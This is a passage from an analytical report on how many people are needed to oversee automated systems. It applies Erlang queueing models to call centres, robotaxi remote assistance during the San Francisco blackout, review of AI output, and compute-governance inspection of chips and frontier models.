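The direction of Erlang A's errors also depends on the load. In simulations with loads below 1, Robbins and colleagues found that the formula understated the chance of waiting by 1.3 points on average, which could lead a manager to hire too few people. In *Evaluating the Fit of the Erlang A Model*, Robbins (2016) then tested loads from 1 to 2 and found that it overstated the chance of waiting by 5 points on average and by up to 24. A manager who raises the formula's estimates to correct them on ordinary days would therefore make them less accurate, on average, in a crisis.

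### Erlang S: staff who are not available

Call-centre records contradict both formulas' assumption that everyone counted is either serving someone or ready to. In *Erlang-S*, Azriel, Feigin and Mandelbaum (2018) describe a half-hour at an American bank in which the number of agents taking calls rose from 44 to 61 within about 11 minutes as calls increased. The 17 extra agents were already there but had been doing something else.

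Erlang S adds three quantities to Erlang A: the chance that an agent stays available after a call, the chance that an unavailable agent steps in when a call arrives, and the rate at which unavailable agents return. All three can change with the length of the queue. Azriel and colleagues estimated them from one hour of each working day in 2004 at an Israeli call centre, then predicted what share of callers would hang up in 2005. Testing on a later year makes this validation rather than calibration, although they gave the formulas the actual number of calls and staff.

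The table shows the results for the first part of 2005. One queue had its own agents, while the other shared two groups of agents with a second type of customer.

| | Queue with its own agents | Queue with shared agents |
|---|---|---|
| Callers who hung up | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| Erlang S, full version | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| Erlang S, simple version | 8.0% | 16.2% |
| Erlang A | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Erlang A, retuned | 9.3% | 31.3% |

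The retuned Erlang A counts everyone present as staff, but treats the time an agent is away after a call as part of the call. In the first queue, this raised the average call length from the measured 241 seconds to 437. A planner who used the measured time and assumed that everyone present was available would have overestimated the team's capacity by a factor of 1.8. With this correction alone, Erlang A did almost as well as the new formula. The correction failed in the second queue, where agents were often away because they were serving other customers.

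Erlang S didn't stay accurate for long. Later in 2005, the share of callers who hung up in the first queue fell to 6.0%, but the full version of Erlang S predicted 11.5%. The simple version, which has three fitted numbers instead of 12, predicted 7.3%. By then the team had grown from about 11 people to 13, and its habits had presumably changed too. Refitting the simple version every 30 days reduced its typical error from 4.7 percentage points to 3.2. In the second queue, the share of callers who hung up rose to 21.5%, but the full version predicted 12.7%.

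### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to respond when a vehicle's software requests help deciding how to proceed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week the vehicles provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles.

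That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Whether that is enough depends on how often vehicles send requests and how long each one takes, and Waymo has published neither figure. Erlang C can be run backwards to estimate the load 70 assistants could handle. With an R of 59, about 11% of requests would have to wait, most of them only briefly. Dividing 59 by an assumed request length in hours gives the number of requests per hour.

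| Assumed length of a request | Requests per hour | Requests per ride | Miles between requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 7,080 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 1 minute | 3,540 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 3 minutes | 1,180 | 0.5 | 20 |

The last two columns are averages over the whole week. If the busiest hours have twice the average number of rides, the team could handle only half as many requests per ride during those hours.

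One old news report suggests that the usual workload is far below these limits. A letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the 2021 report, in which an anonymous former Waymo operator described intervening around 30 times a day. If that rate were still typical and each person worked eight hours a day, 70 people would handle about 260 requests an hour, or one for every nine rides. If each request took a minute, the load would be about 0.06.

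The 70 may also not form a single pool. They include an Event Response Team in the United States that handles emergency services and the aftermath of collisions, and splitting a queue loses some of the benefit of size. The count may include people on breaks, too. At May Mobility, another robotaxi company, breaks take up 80 minutes of a working day from 9:45 to 6:00. Keeping 12 people available there would take an average of 14.3 on shift.

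Erlang C assumes that nobody leaves the queue before being served, which fits robotaxis better than callers. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) says that its vehicles wait until an assistant deals with their request. Erlang C was too pessimistic for call centres because some callers hang up, which shortens the wait for others. A car waiting for permission to cross a junction stays in the queue, and it may hold up traffic and cause more requests. Most AI output that needs a person's approval before use also stays in the queue until someone reviews it.

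### When requests come together

The square-root rule relies on requests arriving independently, so that one vehicle's trouble coincides with another's only by chance. Correlated arrivals break this. If each of N vehicles needs help with probability p at any moment, and r is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number needing help is

$$N p (1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\,r\big]$$

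For 3,000 vehicles and a p of 1%, an average of 30 need help at once. If vehicles need help independently, the standard deviation is 5.4. A correlation of 0.01 between every pair of vehicles raises it to 30, because each vehicle is correlated with 2,999 others. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in the records of ordinary days, and its effect grows with the size of the fleet. Most of the saving that the rule predicts from sharing a queue then disappears.

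The San Francisco power cut mentioned in the first section happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire blacked out nearly a third of the city. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. The cars are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and Waymo reports in its filing no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and some stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

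A calculation from averages would have hidden the danger, because a team that can handle requests spread over an afternoon may be overwhelmed if they all arrive within an hour. Waymo counted more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed successfully that day. If each crossing had needed one minute of an assistant's time, the work would have kept 19 people busy if spread evenly from noon to 6 pm, but 117 if it had all come in one hour. A team of 70 would have finished that hour with 2,800 requests still waiting and needed another 40 minutes to clear them, even if no more had arrived. The real number of requests and the number of assistants on duty that evening are unknown.

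In the comment *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have needed to free particular cars first. Erlang's formulas leave this out because they assume that serving one request doesn't affect the others.

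### What the city recorded

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the regulator, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A backlog lasts longer than the surge that caused it, and the stopped cars were still in the street.

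A Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another held up a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and a third was in the way at the burning substation until firefighters moved it. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes its staff recorded far fewer cases than occurred because they were busy with the emergency.

Waymo's phone line for emergency services was a second queue, and it failed at the same time for the same reason. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, an average of five minutes a call. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the dispatcher was on hold for most of it. Emergency calls were about 40% above normal, so dispatchers had little time to spare. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor eventually called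 Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

Waymo at first refused to say how many vehicles had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on. Waymo cautions that some stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing, but that confuses stops with vehicles. The same summary lists 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car in person.

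Most of the changes Waymo describes reduce the number of requests instead of adding people to answer them. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals also help it react sooner. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune, thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles started having trouble. For rare surges, such measures make more sense than keeping 117 people on duty when 19 can usually do the work. But they deal with dark traffic lights, and an earthquake or a mobile network failure would produce different requests or prevent cars from sending any.

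### Why outsiders can't check the ratio

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, reports that all seven refused to say. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility called its figures confidential and potentially misleading, because companies measure them differently.

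Motional disclosed a little more, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These shares don't show the load, because Motional hasn't disclosed the total number of interactions. At the San Francisco hearing in March, Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles in operation, though it had published the worldwide totals two weeks earlier.

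Without the request rate and average request length, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles is generous or barely enough on a normal day. Even those two figures wouldn't show what happens when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason. For a more direct test, San Francisco has asked the regulator to have companies draw up emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and try them out in exercises with city agencies, on the road if necessary.

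## How many people are needed to review what AI produces

Remote assistants answer every request a vehicle sends, but a team that reviews AI output can choose how much of it to check. The usual staffing formula therefore has an extra input, the share reviewed:

$$\text{reviewers} = \frac{\text{items} \times \text{share reviewed} \times \text{minutes per review}}{\text{minutes per reviewer}}$$

For the 12,000 outputs a day in the first section, the formula gives 120 reviewers if they check everything and 30 if they check a quarter. It leaves out the time staff spend on complaints and corrections, which can follow when an unchecked output contains an error.

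Let s be the share reviewed, r the minutes per review, e the share of outputs with an error, d the share of those errors that a review catches, and R the minutes needed to repair an error that escapes. If the same team does the repairs, the average work per output is

$$s\,r + e\,(1 - s\,d)\,R$$

Suppose that 2% of outputs contain an error and a review catches 80% of them. The team then needs this many people:

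| Share reviewed | Simple formula | If a repair takes 1 hour | If a repair takes 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 130 | 159 |
| 25% | 30 | 69 | 184 |
| None | 0 | 48 | 192 |

Checking less still saves work when each repair takes one hour, though much less than the simple formula predicts. It adds work when each repair takes four hours. The break-even repair time is just over three hours, where a 3-minute review saves 3 minutes of repairs on average. This counts only the team's own time, so a review may be worth doing even when repairs are shorter if errors harm other people.

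### When errors come back as long repairs

Rework also affects waiting times, because repairs tend to be much longer than reviews. Bartolucci and Vivo's 2026 model, mentioned in the first section, works out the effect. Tasks arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, and the team can do C hours of work per hour. People can do each task by hand, or an AI system can draft it and a person can check the draft for r hours. The chance that an error gets past the reviewer is

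$$p(r) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-\kappa r}$$

Here p₀ is the chance of an error with no review, p∞ is the chance of one that no amount of review would catch, and κ is the reviewer's skill. The first minutes of checking catch the most. An error that escapes returns for R hours of rework, so a task takes r hours if all goes well and r + R hours if it doesn't. If T is the total human time a task takes, the average wait is

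$$W = \frac{\lambda\,E[T^2]}{2C\,(C - \lambda\,E[T])}$$

where E means the average. This is the one-person waiting formula from the previous section, with the variability factor absorbed into E[T²]. A few very long tasks can therefore lengthen the wait even when the average task is short.

Suppose a team has a capacity of 1 and a task done by hand takes 1 hour on average, with a c² of 0.25, so the average of T² is 1.25. With AI, a review takes 0.2 hours and 5% of cases return for 8 hours of rework. The average work per task falls to 0.2 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.6 hours, but the average of T² rises to 0.95 × 0.2² + 0.05 × 8.2² = 3.4.

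| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average work per task | 1 hour | 0.6 hours |
| Load at 0.5 tasks an hour | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average wait at 0.5 tasks an hour | 0.63 hours | 1.21 hours |
| Load at 0.9 tasks an hour | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Average wait at 0.9 tasks an hour | 5.6 hours | 3.3 hours |

At 0.5 tasks an hour, the team has plenty of spare time either way. Saving more of it does little for waiting times, so the main effect of AI is that new tasks sometimes get stuck behind an eight-hour repair. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the manual team has almost no spare time and its queue is long. Cutting the load to 0.54 then helps more than the long repairs hurt. AI shortens the wait when

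$$\frac{3.4}{1 - 0.6\lambda} < \frac{1.25}{1 - \lambda}$$

which is true above about 0.81 tasks an hour. Using AI for only some of the tasks gives a wait between the two extremes, because the model assumes that all tasks suit AI equally well.

Bartolucci and Vivo derived these formulas mathematically and did not fit them to records of real teams. Their most important simplification is to treat the team as one fast worker, so a long repair blocks every task behind it. When ten people share a queue, the other nine can keep working while one handles a long repair. For ten people and 5 tasks an hour, the one-worker formula gives average waits of 3.8 minutes by hand and 7.3 minutes with AI. The usual approximation for several people, Erlang C multiplied by the variability factor, gives about 16 seconds by hand and 2 seconds with AI, so the wait is shorter with AI instead of longer. At 8 tasks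 an hour, the same approximation gives about 8 minutes by hand and 1 minute with AI.

The paradox therefore applies mainly to very small teams, but it can still affect large organisations, because Bartolucci and Vivo interpret C as the capacity of whichever staff are scarce, often a few senior reviewers. Even a lone reviewer could avoid much of the problem by setting a repair aside whenever a new draft arrives. In the example with 0.5 tasks an hour, new drafts would then wait about 40 seconds on average, although repairs would take longer to finish.

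### Relieving an overloaded team

If 1.2 tasks arrive each hour, the manual team has a load of 1.2 and its backlog grows without limit. AI can relieve it only if it reduces the total human time per task, including rework:

$$r + p(r)\,\mu_R < \tau_H$$

Here μ_R is the average length of a repair and τ_H is the average time by hand. Producing drafts quickly is not enough. The team must also use AI for a large enough share of tasks. If τ_A is the average human time with AI, that share has to exceed

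$$x_c = \frac{\lambda\tau_H - C}{\lambda(\tau_H - \tau_A)} = \frac{1.2 - 1}{1.2 \times 0.4} \approx 42\%$$

Barely passing this threshold stops the endless growth but leaves very long waits. With AI on half the tasks, the load is 0.96 and the average wait is 35 hours. With AI on all of them, the load is 0.72 and the average wait is 7.3 hours.

The result is sensitive to how many errors get past review. If 8% of cases return instead of 5%, the load with AI on every task is 1.01, and the team is overloaded again. At 10%, AI saves no time. A planner also has to count repairs that customers, auditors or another department have to make, because leaving them out overstates the time AI saves.

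### When the AI becomes less reliable

A system's error rate can change after launch, for example because users start sending it different material. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a service that switches at random between reliable and unreliable periods. For each item, the service either accepts the AI's decision or passes the item to a person for review. It should pass the item on when the expected cost of an AI error is at least the cost of the review plus the cost of delaying everything else in the queue.

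Wang and Rachev conclude that fewer items should go to people as the queue grows, because each one delays more work. They also conclude that more items should go to people when the AI becomes less reliable, but only if the added risk of errors outweighs the added harm from delay. In that case, an unreliable period increases the demand for reviewers when their time is most valuable.

They also derive a limit on what any such rule can achieve. Suppose safety requires people to review 4 items a minute in reliable periods, which make up 80% of the time, and 9 a minute in unreliable ones. The long-run average is

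$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 9 = 5 \text{ items a minute}$$

Reviewers who can handle 6 a minute will keep up in the long run. If they could handle only 4.5, the service would have to let the queue grow forever or sometimes accept decisions it considers unsafe.

This condition uses only averages, so it doesn't depend on how long each unreliable period lasts. In the example, the backlog grows by 3 items a minute while the AI is unreliable. After five minutes, the backlog is 15 items, which the team clears in under eight minutes once the AI recovers. After five days, it is 21,600 items, which take 7.5 days to clear if the AI stays reliable, or about 15 days if items keep arriving at the long-run average of 5 a minute. Wang and Rachev say that repairing a model can take hours to weeks, but the average unreliable period in their simulation lasts five minutes.

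That simulation imitates content moderation. Ten items arrive each minute, and five reviewers each handle 1.2 a minute, so together they can handle 6 (the paper mistakenly gives 7.5). The simulation compares three rules for choosing which items the reviewers see.

| Rule | Average cost | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk threshold | 58.4 | 40.9% |
| Adjusts to the queue only | 27.0 | 4.7% |
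| Adjusts to the queue and the AI's reliability | 26.1 | 2.5% |

The large gap between the first two rows is little evidence of the value of adjusting to the queue, because the fixed threshold was poorly chosen. On average, only 0.22 items were waiting or under review, so the five reviewers saw about 3% of the items and were idle nearly all the time. On the same inputs, a fixed rule that sends people every item with a risk score above 0.3 would cost about 23 a minute: 12.5 for AI errors, 8.4 for reviews and 2.2 for delay. If the paper's costs are also per minute, as the figure for its fixed rule suggests, this simple rule would cost less than the supposedly optimal one.

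### When reviewers are under pressure

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never tire or make mistakes. Bartolucci and Vivo let reviewers respond to a long queue by checking less. In their model, a reviewer first judges the chance π that a draft contains an error and then chooses a review time r that minimises

$$\theta r + K\pi e^{-\kappa r}$$

K is the loss from an escaped error, and θ is the value of an hour of review time, which rises with the queue because everything else has to wait. The reviewer accepts a draft without checking it if π is below θ/(κK). In one example, risky drafts become more common while the total number of drafts stays the same. The extra review work lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer accepts riskier drafts unchecked.

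This derivation probably overstates how far a sensible reviewer would go. It raises the cost of review time as the queue grows but keeps the cost of an escaped error fixed, even though repairs use the same scarce hours. If each repair hour also costs θ, on top of K for other harm, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{\theta}{\kappa\,(K + \theta\mu_R)}$$

At the same values of θ, the thresholds in the example would be about 8% and 17%. When a review saves more repair time than it takes, skipping it makes the queue longer, as with the four-hour repairs above. Reviewers might still skip it if the repair would come much later or a colleague would have to do it.

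Observations of real reviewers do show that time pressure affects their work. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a 1997 study that measured radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms. Over 100 readings in a row, the share of patients they called back, among those who needed it, fell from 78% to 66%. The share they missed rose by more than half, from 22% to 34%.

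If the share of cases that return in the worked example rose by the same proportion, from 5% to 7.7%, the average wait with AI at 0.9 tasks an hour would rise from 3.3 hours to 8.9. That is longer than the 5.6 hours by hand. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that reviewers are as tired all day as the radiologists were at the end, and that people doing the work by hand don't tire. Checking AI output may be more or less tiring than reading X-ray films.

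Zhang and colleagues used simulated people to study how best to share work between AI and a person who tires. When the simulated person's accuracy stayed above 80%, sharing the work was no better than giving it all to one of them. When accuracy fell with fatigue, sharing did better than either alone. They also applied the radiologists' rate of decline to a simulated expert classifying images of colon tissue, so this was not a test on real reviewers. Their simulation assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people recover fully between sessions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes from another model, not yet tested on people, that sending more decisions to human reviewers can reduce safety once they tire.

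### Limiting review time

One response is to limit how much each person reviews. Naito suggests setting the limit from an institution's own records. For each type of task, the institution would plot daily workload against errors, such as missed defects and approvals it later had to reverse, and keep the workload below the point where errors start to rise.

Counting only the errors that reviewers catch is misleading. Out of 1,000 errors, reviewers who perform like the fresh radiologists catch 780 and miss 220, while tired ones catch 660 and miss 340. A manager who saw only the drop from 780 to 660 would think that quality had improved. Naito therefore recommends regular checks with planted errors, so that the institution knows how many there were to find.

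A limit like this can change the staffing estimate more than most of the other omissions can. If records showed that accuracy falls after three hours of review a day rather than five, the estimate would rise from 120 reviewers to 200.

Limiting a team's weekly review hours protects the quality of each review but doesn't stop a backlog from forming. If the team can spend 100 hours a week on reviews and 110 hours of review work arrive, the backlog grows by 10 hours a week and reaches 520 hours after a year. The institution then has to hire people, turn work away or accept longer delays.

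Naito expects this choice to get harder in places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI. Naito simulated 100,000 combinations of growth rates. In the median case, if institutions only add reviewers, 82% of the work exceeds their capacity after ten years. With limits on submissions and longer waits for unusually complex ones, 50% still does. These percentages depend on the assumption that the number of submissions grows by 10–27% a year and the time each one takes grows by 10–40% a year. If the time per submission didn't grow, limiting the number of submissions would alone keep the work within capacity for the full 30 years of the simulation.

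### How long a decision can wait

For some decisions, a slow review is as bad as none. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes as a design rule that when an AI agent asks a person before acting, the average wait for a reviewer should be shorter than the time in which the action can still be undone. In the paper's example, a company requires approval for purchase orders of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if nobody decides within 600 seconds.

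Besanson calculates the average wait with Erlang C, which lets a planner check whether staffing meets a legal requirement for human oversight. But meeting the requirement on average is not enough. In the previous section's example, 11 people handled 100 requests an hour at 6 minutes each. The average wait was 4.1 minutes, below a 10-minute limit, but about 13% of requests would wait longer than 10 minutes.

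The rule also counts only the time before a review begins, although the decision comes when the review ends. Adding the 6-minute review brings the average time to a decision to 10.1 minutes, which is over the limit. Hiring more people can't fully solve this, because with the exponential task lengths that Erlang C assumes, 19% of reviews take more than 10 minutes even if they all start immediately. A planner therefore needs to know what share of decisions are made within the limit, counting both the wait and the review.

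Refusing requests that have waited too long shortens the queue for the rest, just as it gets shorter when impatient callers hang up. But it blocks legitimate actions, and people may submit them again. How much the delay matters depends on the action. A refused purchase order can usually go through the next day, while a late decision to stop a harmful action may be useless.

### Mixed teams of people and AI agents

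When AI does some of the checking as well as the original work, a planner can no longer estimate the number of reviewers separately from the rest of the team. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* handles this by simulating software development in sprints, which are fixed periods of work such as two weeks. In each sprint, developers and AI agents add features, introduce bugs, and find and fix some of those bugs. Any bugs left at a release reach users and add to the cost. The program searches for the cheapest team that can keep up with demand for new features, and repeats the search for 432 combinations of assumptions.

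Bugs that reached users were the largest cost, ahead of developers' pay and the agents' computing. The best teams therefore spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. Better agents saved more money than cheaper ones because they made fewer mistakes and needed less supervision. Teams with highly capable agents usually cost less than teams of people alone, but teams with weaker agents did not consistently cost less.

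With the most capable and cheapest agents, developers spent a median of 88–90% of their coding time fixing bugs and left most new features to the agents. At realistic speeds of development, the best teams still spent more on people than on agents. No fixed ratio of people to agents suited every project.

In the simulation behind these findings, five of the eight kinds of agent take up developers' time because someone has to supervise them. The agents that review code and look for security flaws are assumed to need no supervision, and the bugs they report go straight onto the list of things to fix. If people had to confirm those reports, every extra reviewing agent would add to the human reviewing needed, and heavy spending on automated checks might no longer be the cheapest choice. A team could measure this extra work by recording how many of the reported bugs are real and how long developers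 take to find out.

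## How many inspectors, evaluators and safety researchers are needed

A review team tries to catch as many errors as it can, but inspectors who enforce a rule often need to find only one violation to show that somebody broke it. This makes the number of checks they need fairly easy to calculate.

Suppose 1% of a company's chips took part in a forbidden training run. A randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 0.99, so n of them are all clean with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, that has to fall to 0.05:

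$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298$$

If 1% of chips are in violation, a sample of 298 is enough whether the stock is 100,000 chips or ten million. The share in violation matters much more than the size of the stock, because for small shares the required sample is about 3 divided by the share. But a forbidden run needs a certain number of chips however large the stock is, so the share falls as the stock grows. If a run needs 1,000 chips, inspectors have to check 298 in a stock of 100,000 and about 3,000 in a stock of a million.

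The formula also assumes that inspectors choose chips at random, can reach every chip and can recognise every violation. If concealment works half the time, the share of chips with detectable violations falls to 0.5% and the required sample rises to 598.

Clustering of violating chips makes them harder to detect only if inspectors visit fewer sites to reduce travel. Suppose the company has 100 data centres with 1,000 chips each, and all the violating chips are in one of them. A random sample of 298 chips still has a 95% chance of including a violating chip, but inspectors would have to visit about 95 sites. If they instead checked 100 chips at each of three sites, they would check about as many chips but have only a 3% chance of finding a violating one.

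Inspecting a larger sample can't make up for limited access, because an owner who can close 1% of sites to inspectors will put the violating chips there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has this problem in Iran. In March 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that it had gone more than eight months without access to Iran's declared enriched uranium. It therefore couldn't reach a conclusion for 2025 about material that included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

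### Sampling chips to find a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that governments check compliance with rules on large training runs by sampling chips. At random times, each chip's firmware would copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash, a short code that in practice only that copy could produce. The owner would keep a record of the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. The owner would have to produce a training record that accounts for each hash, so a single chip could expose a whole run.

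If inspectors sample once per period of T days and the run lasts one period, the number of chips to check is

$$s = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1 - \dfrac{H}{aTC}\,\big(1 - e^{-fT}\big)\right)}$$

This is the earlier formula with a calculated share. H is the run's size in FLOP and a is the FLOP one chip can do in a day, so a run of T days needs H/(aT) chips. Dividing that by the total stock of chips, C, gives the share. The last bracket is the chance that a chip saved at least one copy during the run, which is 95% if it saves one every ten days on average and T is 30. The target probability of detection is p.

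Shavit's main example covers the whole world, because companies or countries could pool their chips. It has ten million chips, each capable of 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The run would occupy about 1,270 chips for 30 days, or one in every 7,900 chips. To have a 90% chance of detecting it, inspectors would need to check about 19,000 chips every 30 days, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

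For small shares, the same inputs reduce to a simpler rule:

$$\text{checks per year} \approx 2.42 \times \frac{\text{FLOP all the chips could do in a year}}{\text{FLOP in the run}}$$

The number of inspectors needed therefore grows as fast as the world's computing capacity, unless governments raise the threshold. In their forecast of model counts, Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the capacity available for AI grows 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, the number needed would rise from 232 to about 1,170 in two years.

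The figure of 1,000 chips per inspector per year also looks optimistic, because inspectors spend most of the year outside the facilities they inspect. Tempus, in *Progress in safeguards*, reports that the IAEA had 137 inspector-years available in 1983 and spent 6,727 days inside facilities, or 49 days per inspector. To check 1,000 chips in 49 days, an inspector would have to check about 20 a day. At five a day, an inspector would check 245 a year. Shavit suggests bringing chips to a central site, which would save some travel.

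| One change to Shavit's example | Inspectors |
|---|---|
| None | 232 |
| Run achieves 30% hardware utilization instead of 100% | 70 |
| 50% chance of detection instead of 90% | 70 |
| Run exceeds the legal limit by half instead of doubling it | 463 |
| Each inspector checks 245 chips a year | 945 |
| Two more years of growth in computing capacity | 1,170 |

Shavit's 90% in the fourth row applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, copies of the model saved before that point aren't evidence of a violation, because the owner could have stopped there. A run of 1.5 times the limit leaves half as much evidence as a run of twice the limit.

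An owner gains little by changing how many chips a run uses and for how long. If the run uses fewer chips for longer, each round of sampling is less likely to hit one of them, but there are more rounds, and Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5%. Using ten times as many chips for three days makes the run easier to catch, because 2.7 times as many chips hold evidence, even though each has only a 26% chance of having saved a copy.

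Unmonitored chips are a much bigger weakness. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and Shavit expects some chips would need exemptions for work such as climate modelling. The guarantee covers only the chips that owners let inspectors monitor, so hiring more inspectors doesn't help with the rest.

### The nuclear rule sets a ceiling

Nuclear inspection has had a staffing formula since 1972, set out in paragraph 80 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153), the model for agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A man-year counts as 300 days of inspection. The formula's variable E is the larger of a facility's inventory and its annual throughput, measured in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, and a kilogram of material less suited to weapons counts as less.

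| Facility | Maximum routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | One-sixth of a man-year (50 days) |
| Other facility with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30√E days, or 1.5 man-years (450 days) if that is more |
| Any other facility | One-third of a man-year (100 days) plus 0.4E days |

Facilities with five effective kilograms or less get at most one routine inspection a year. The paragraph that sets this limit protects countries from too much inspection and doesn't estimate how much is needed. A neighbouring paragraph requires the agency to keep inspections to the minimum that still works.

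Because the formula uses a square root, the inspection ceiling rises more slowly than the number of random checks needed. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. In a plant with 1,000 kg, that is 0.8% of the material, and the ceiling is 949 days. In a plant with 4,000 kg, it is 0.2%, so inspectors who checked random items would need four times as many checks, but the ceiling only doubles.

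In practice, the agency had too few inspectors to reach the ceiling. The rule would have allowed 7,350 days of inspection at the 147 power reactors under safeguards in 1983, more than the IAEA spent on all 520 installations it inspected that year. Tempus, who ran the safeguards department, wrote that the effort was still far below the level agreed with governments, although it had risen by a third in two years. Inspectors fully met their goals at 46% of the facilities they inspected. Tempus argued that this could still deter cheating if nobody could predict which facilities those would be, and that a detection probability well below 90% might be enough.

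Inspectors also found more than 420 anomalies in 1983, most of them minor, and follow-up work explained all but one. The sampling formula doesn't include this follow-up work. If one in a thousand clean chips looked as if someone had tampered with it, Shavit's 232,000 checks would produce 232 false alarms a year. If each alarm took one inspector a month to investigate, that would require another 19 inspectors.

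Inspection effort has since levelled off. IAEA inspectors spent nearly 14,000 days in the field in 2018 and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, just over 14,000 in 2023. The IAEA reported in 2018 that the amount of material under safeguards had grown by nearly a quarter since 2010 without a matching rise in its budget.

### Models to examine

An authority that examines AI models can estimate the staff it needs by multiplying the number of models by the staff time each one takes. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, up from about 30 in April 2025. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30–40% would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

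Every model count for 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's 90% interval, but the method had been fitted to data from the same years, so this was mostly calibration. The forecast for the end of 2024 is slightly better evidence. It was 23 models, compared with the 24 Epoch AI had counted, but it used the known size of that year's largest model.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method for the higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It projected about 30 models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, compared with Kumar and Manning's median of 24. Both forecasts are hard to check because the counts depend largely on outsiders' estimates of compute.

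Staffing depends more on what the authority does with the models. The 165 is a running total, and the median forecast implies only about 48 new models in 2028. If examining one takes ten person-months, examining those 48 would take about 40 person-years.

| Models examined in 2028 | Number | Full-time examiners |
|---|---|---|
| New models with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest | 15 | 13 |
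| New models above 10²⁵ FLOP | 48 | 40 |
| Three versions of each new model above 10²⁵ FLOP | 144 | 120 |
| Every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, old and new | 165 | 138 |

Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, but an authority might want to examine both. The authority might also ignore models that are never offered in its territory. The first row shows the effect of a threshold that rises with the largest model. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year to exceed such a threshold through 2028, so the workload would stay roughly constant.

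Ten person-months is an illustrative figure, and a single average could badly mislead planners. In nuclear inspection, the average in 1983 was 13 days per installation, but the figure ranged from less than a day at the simplest sites to 140 days at plants that reprocess used fuel. An authority that budgets for the average model could run out of staff after a few difficult ones, even if it correctly forecasts the number of models.

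### Choosing which risk reports to read

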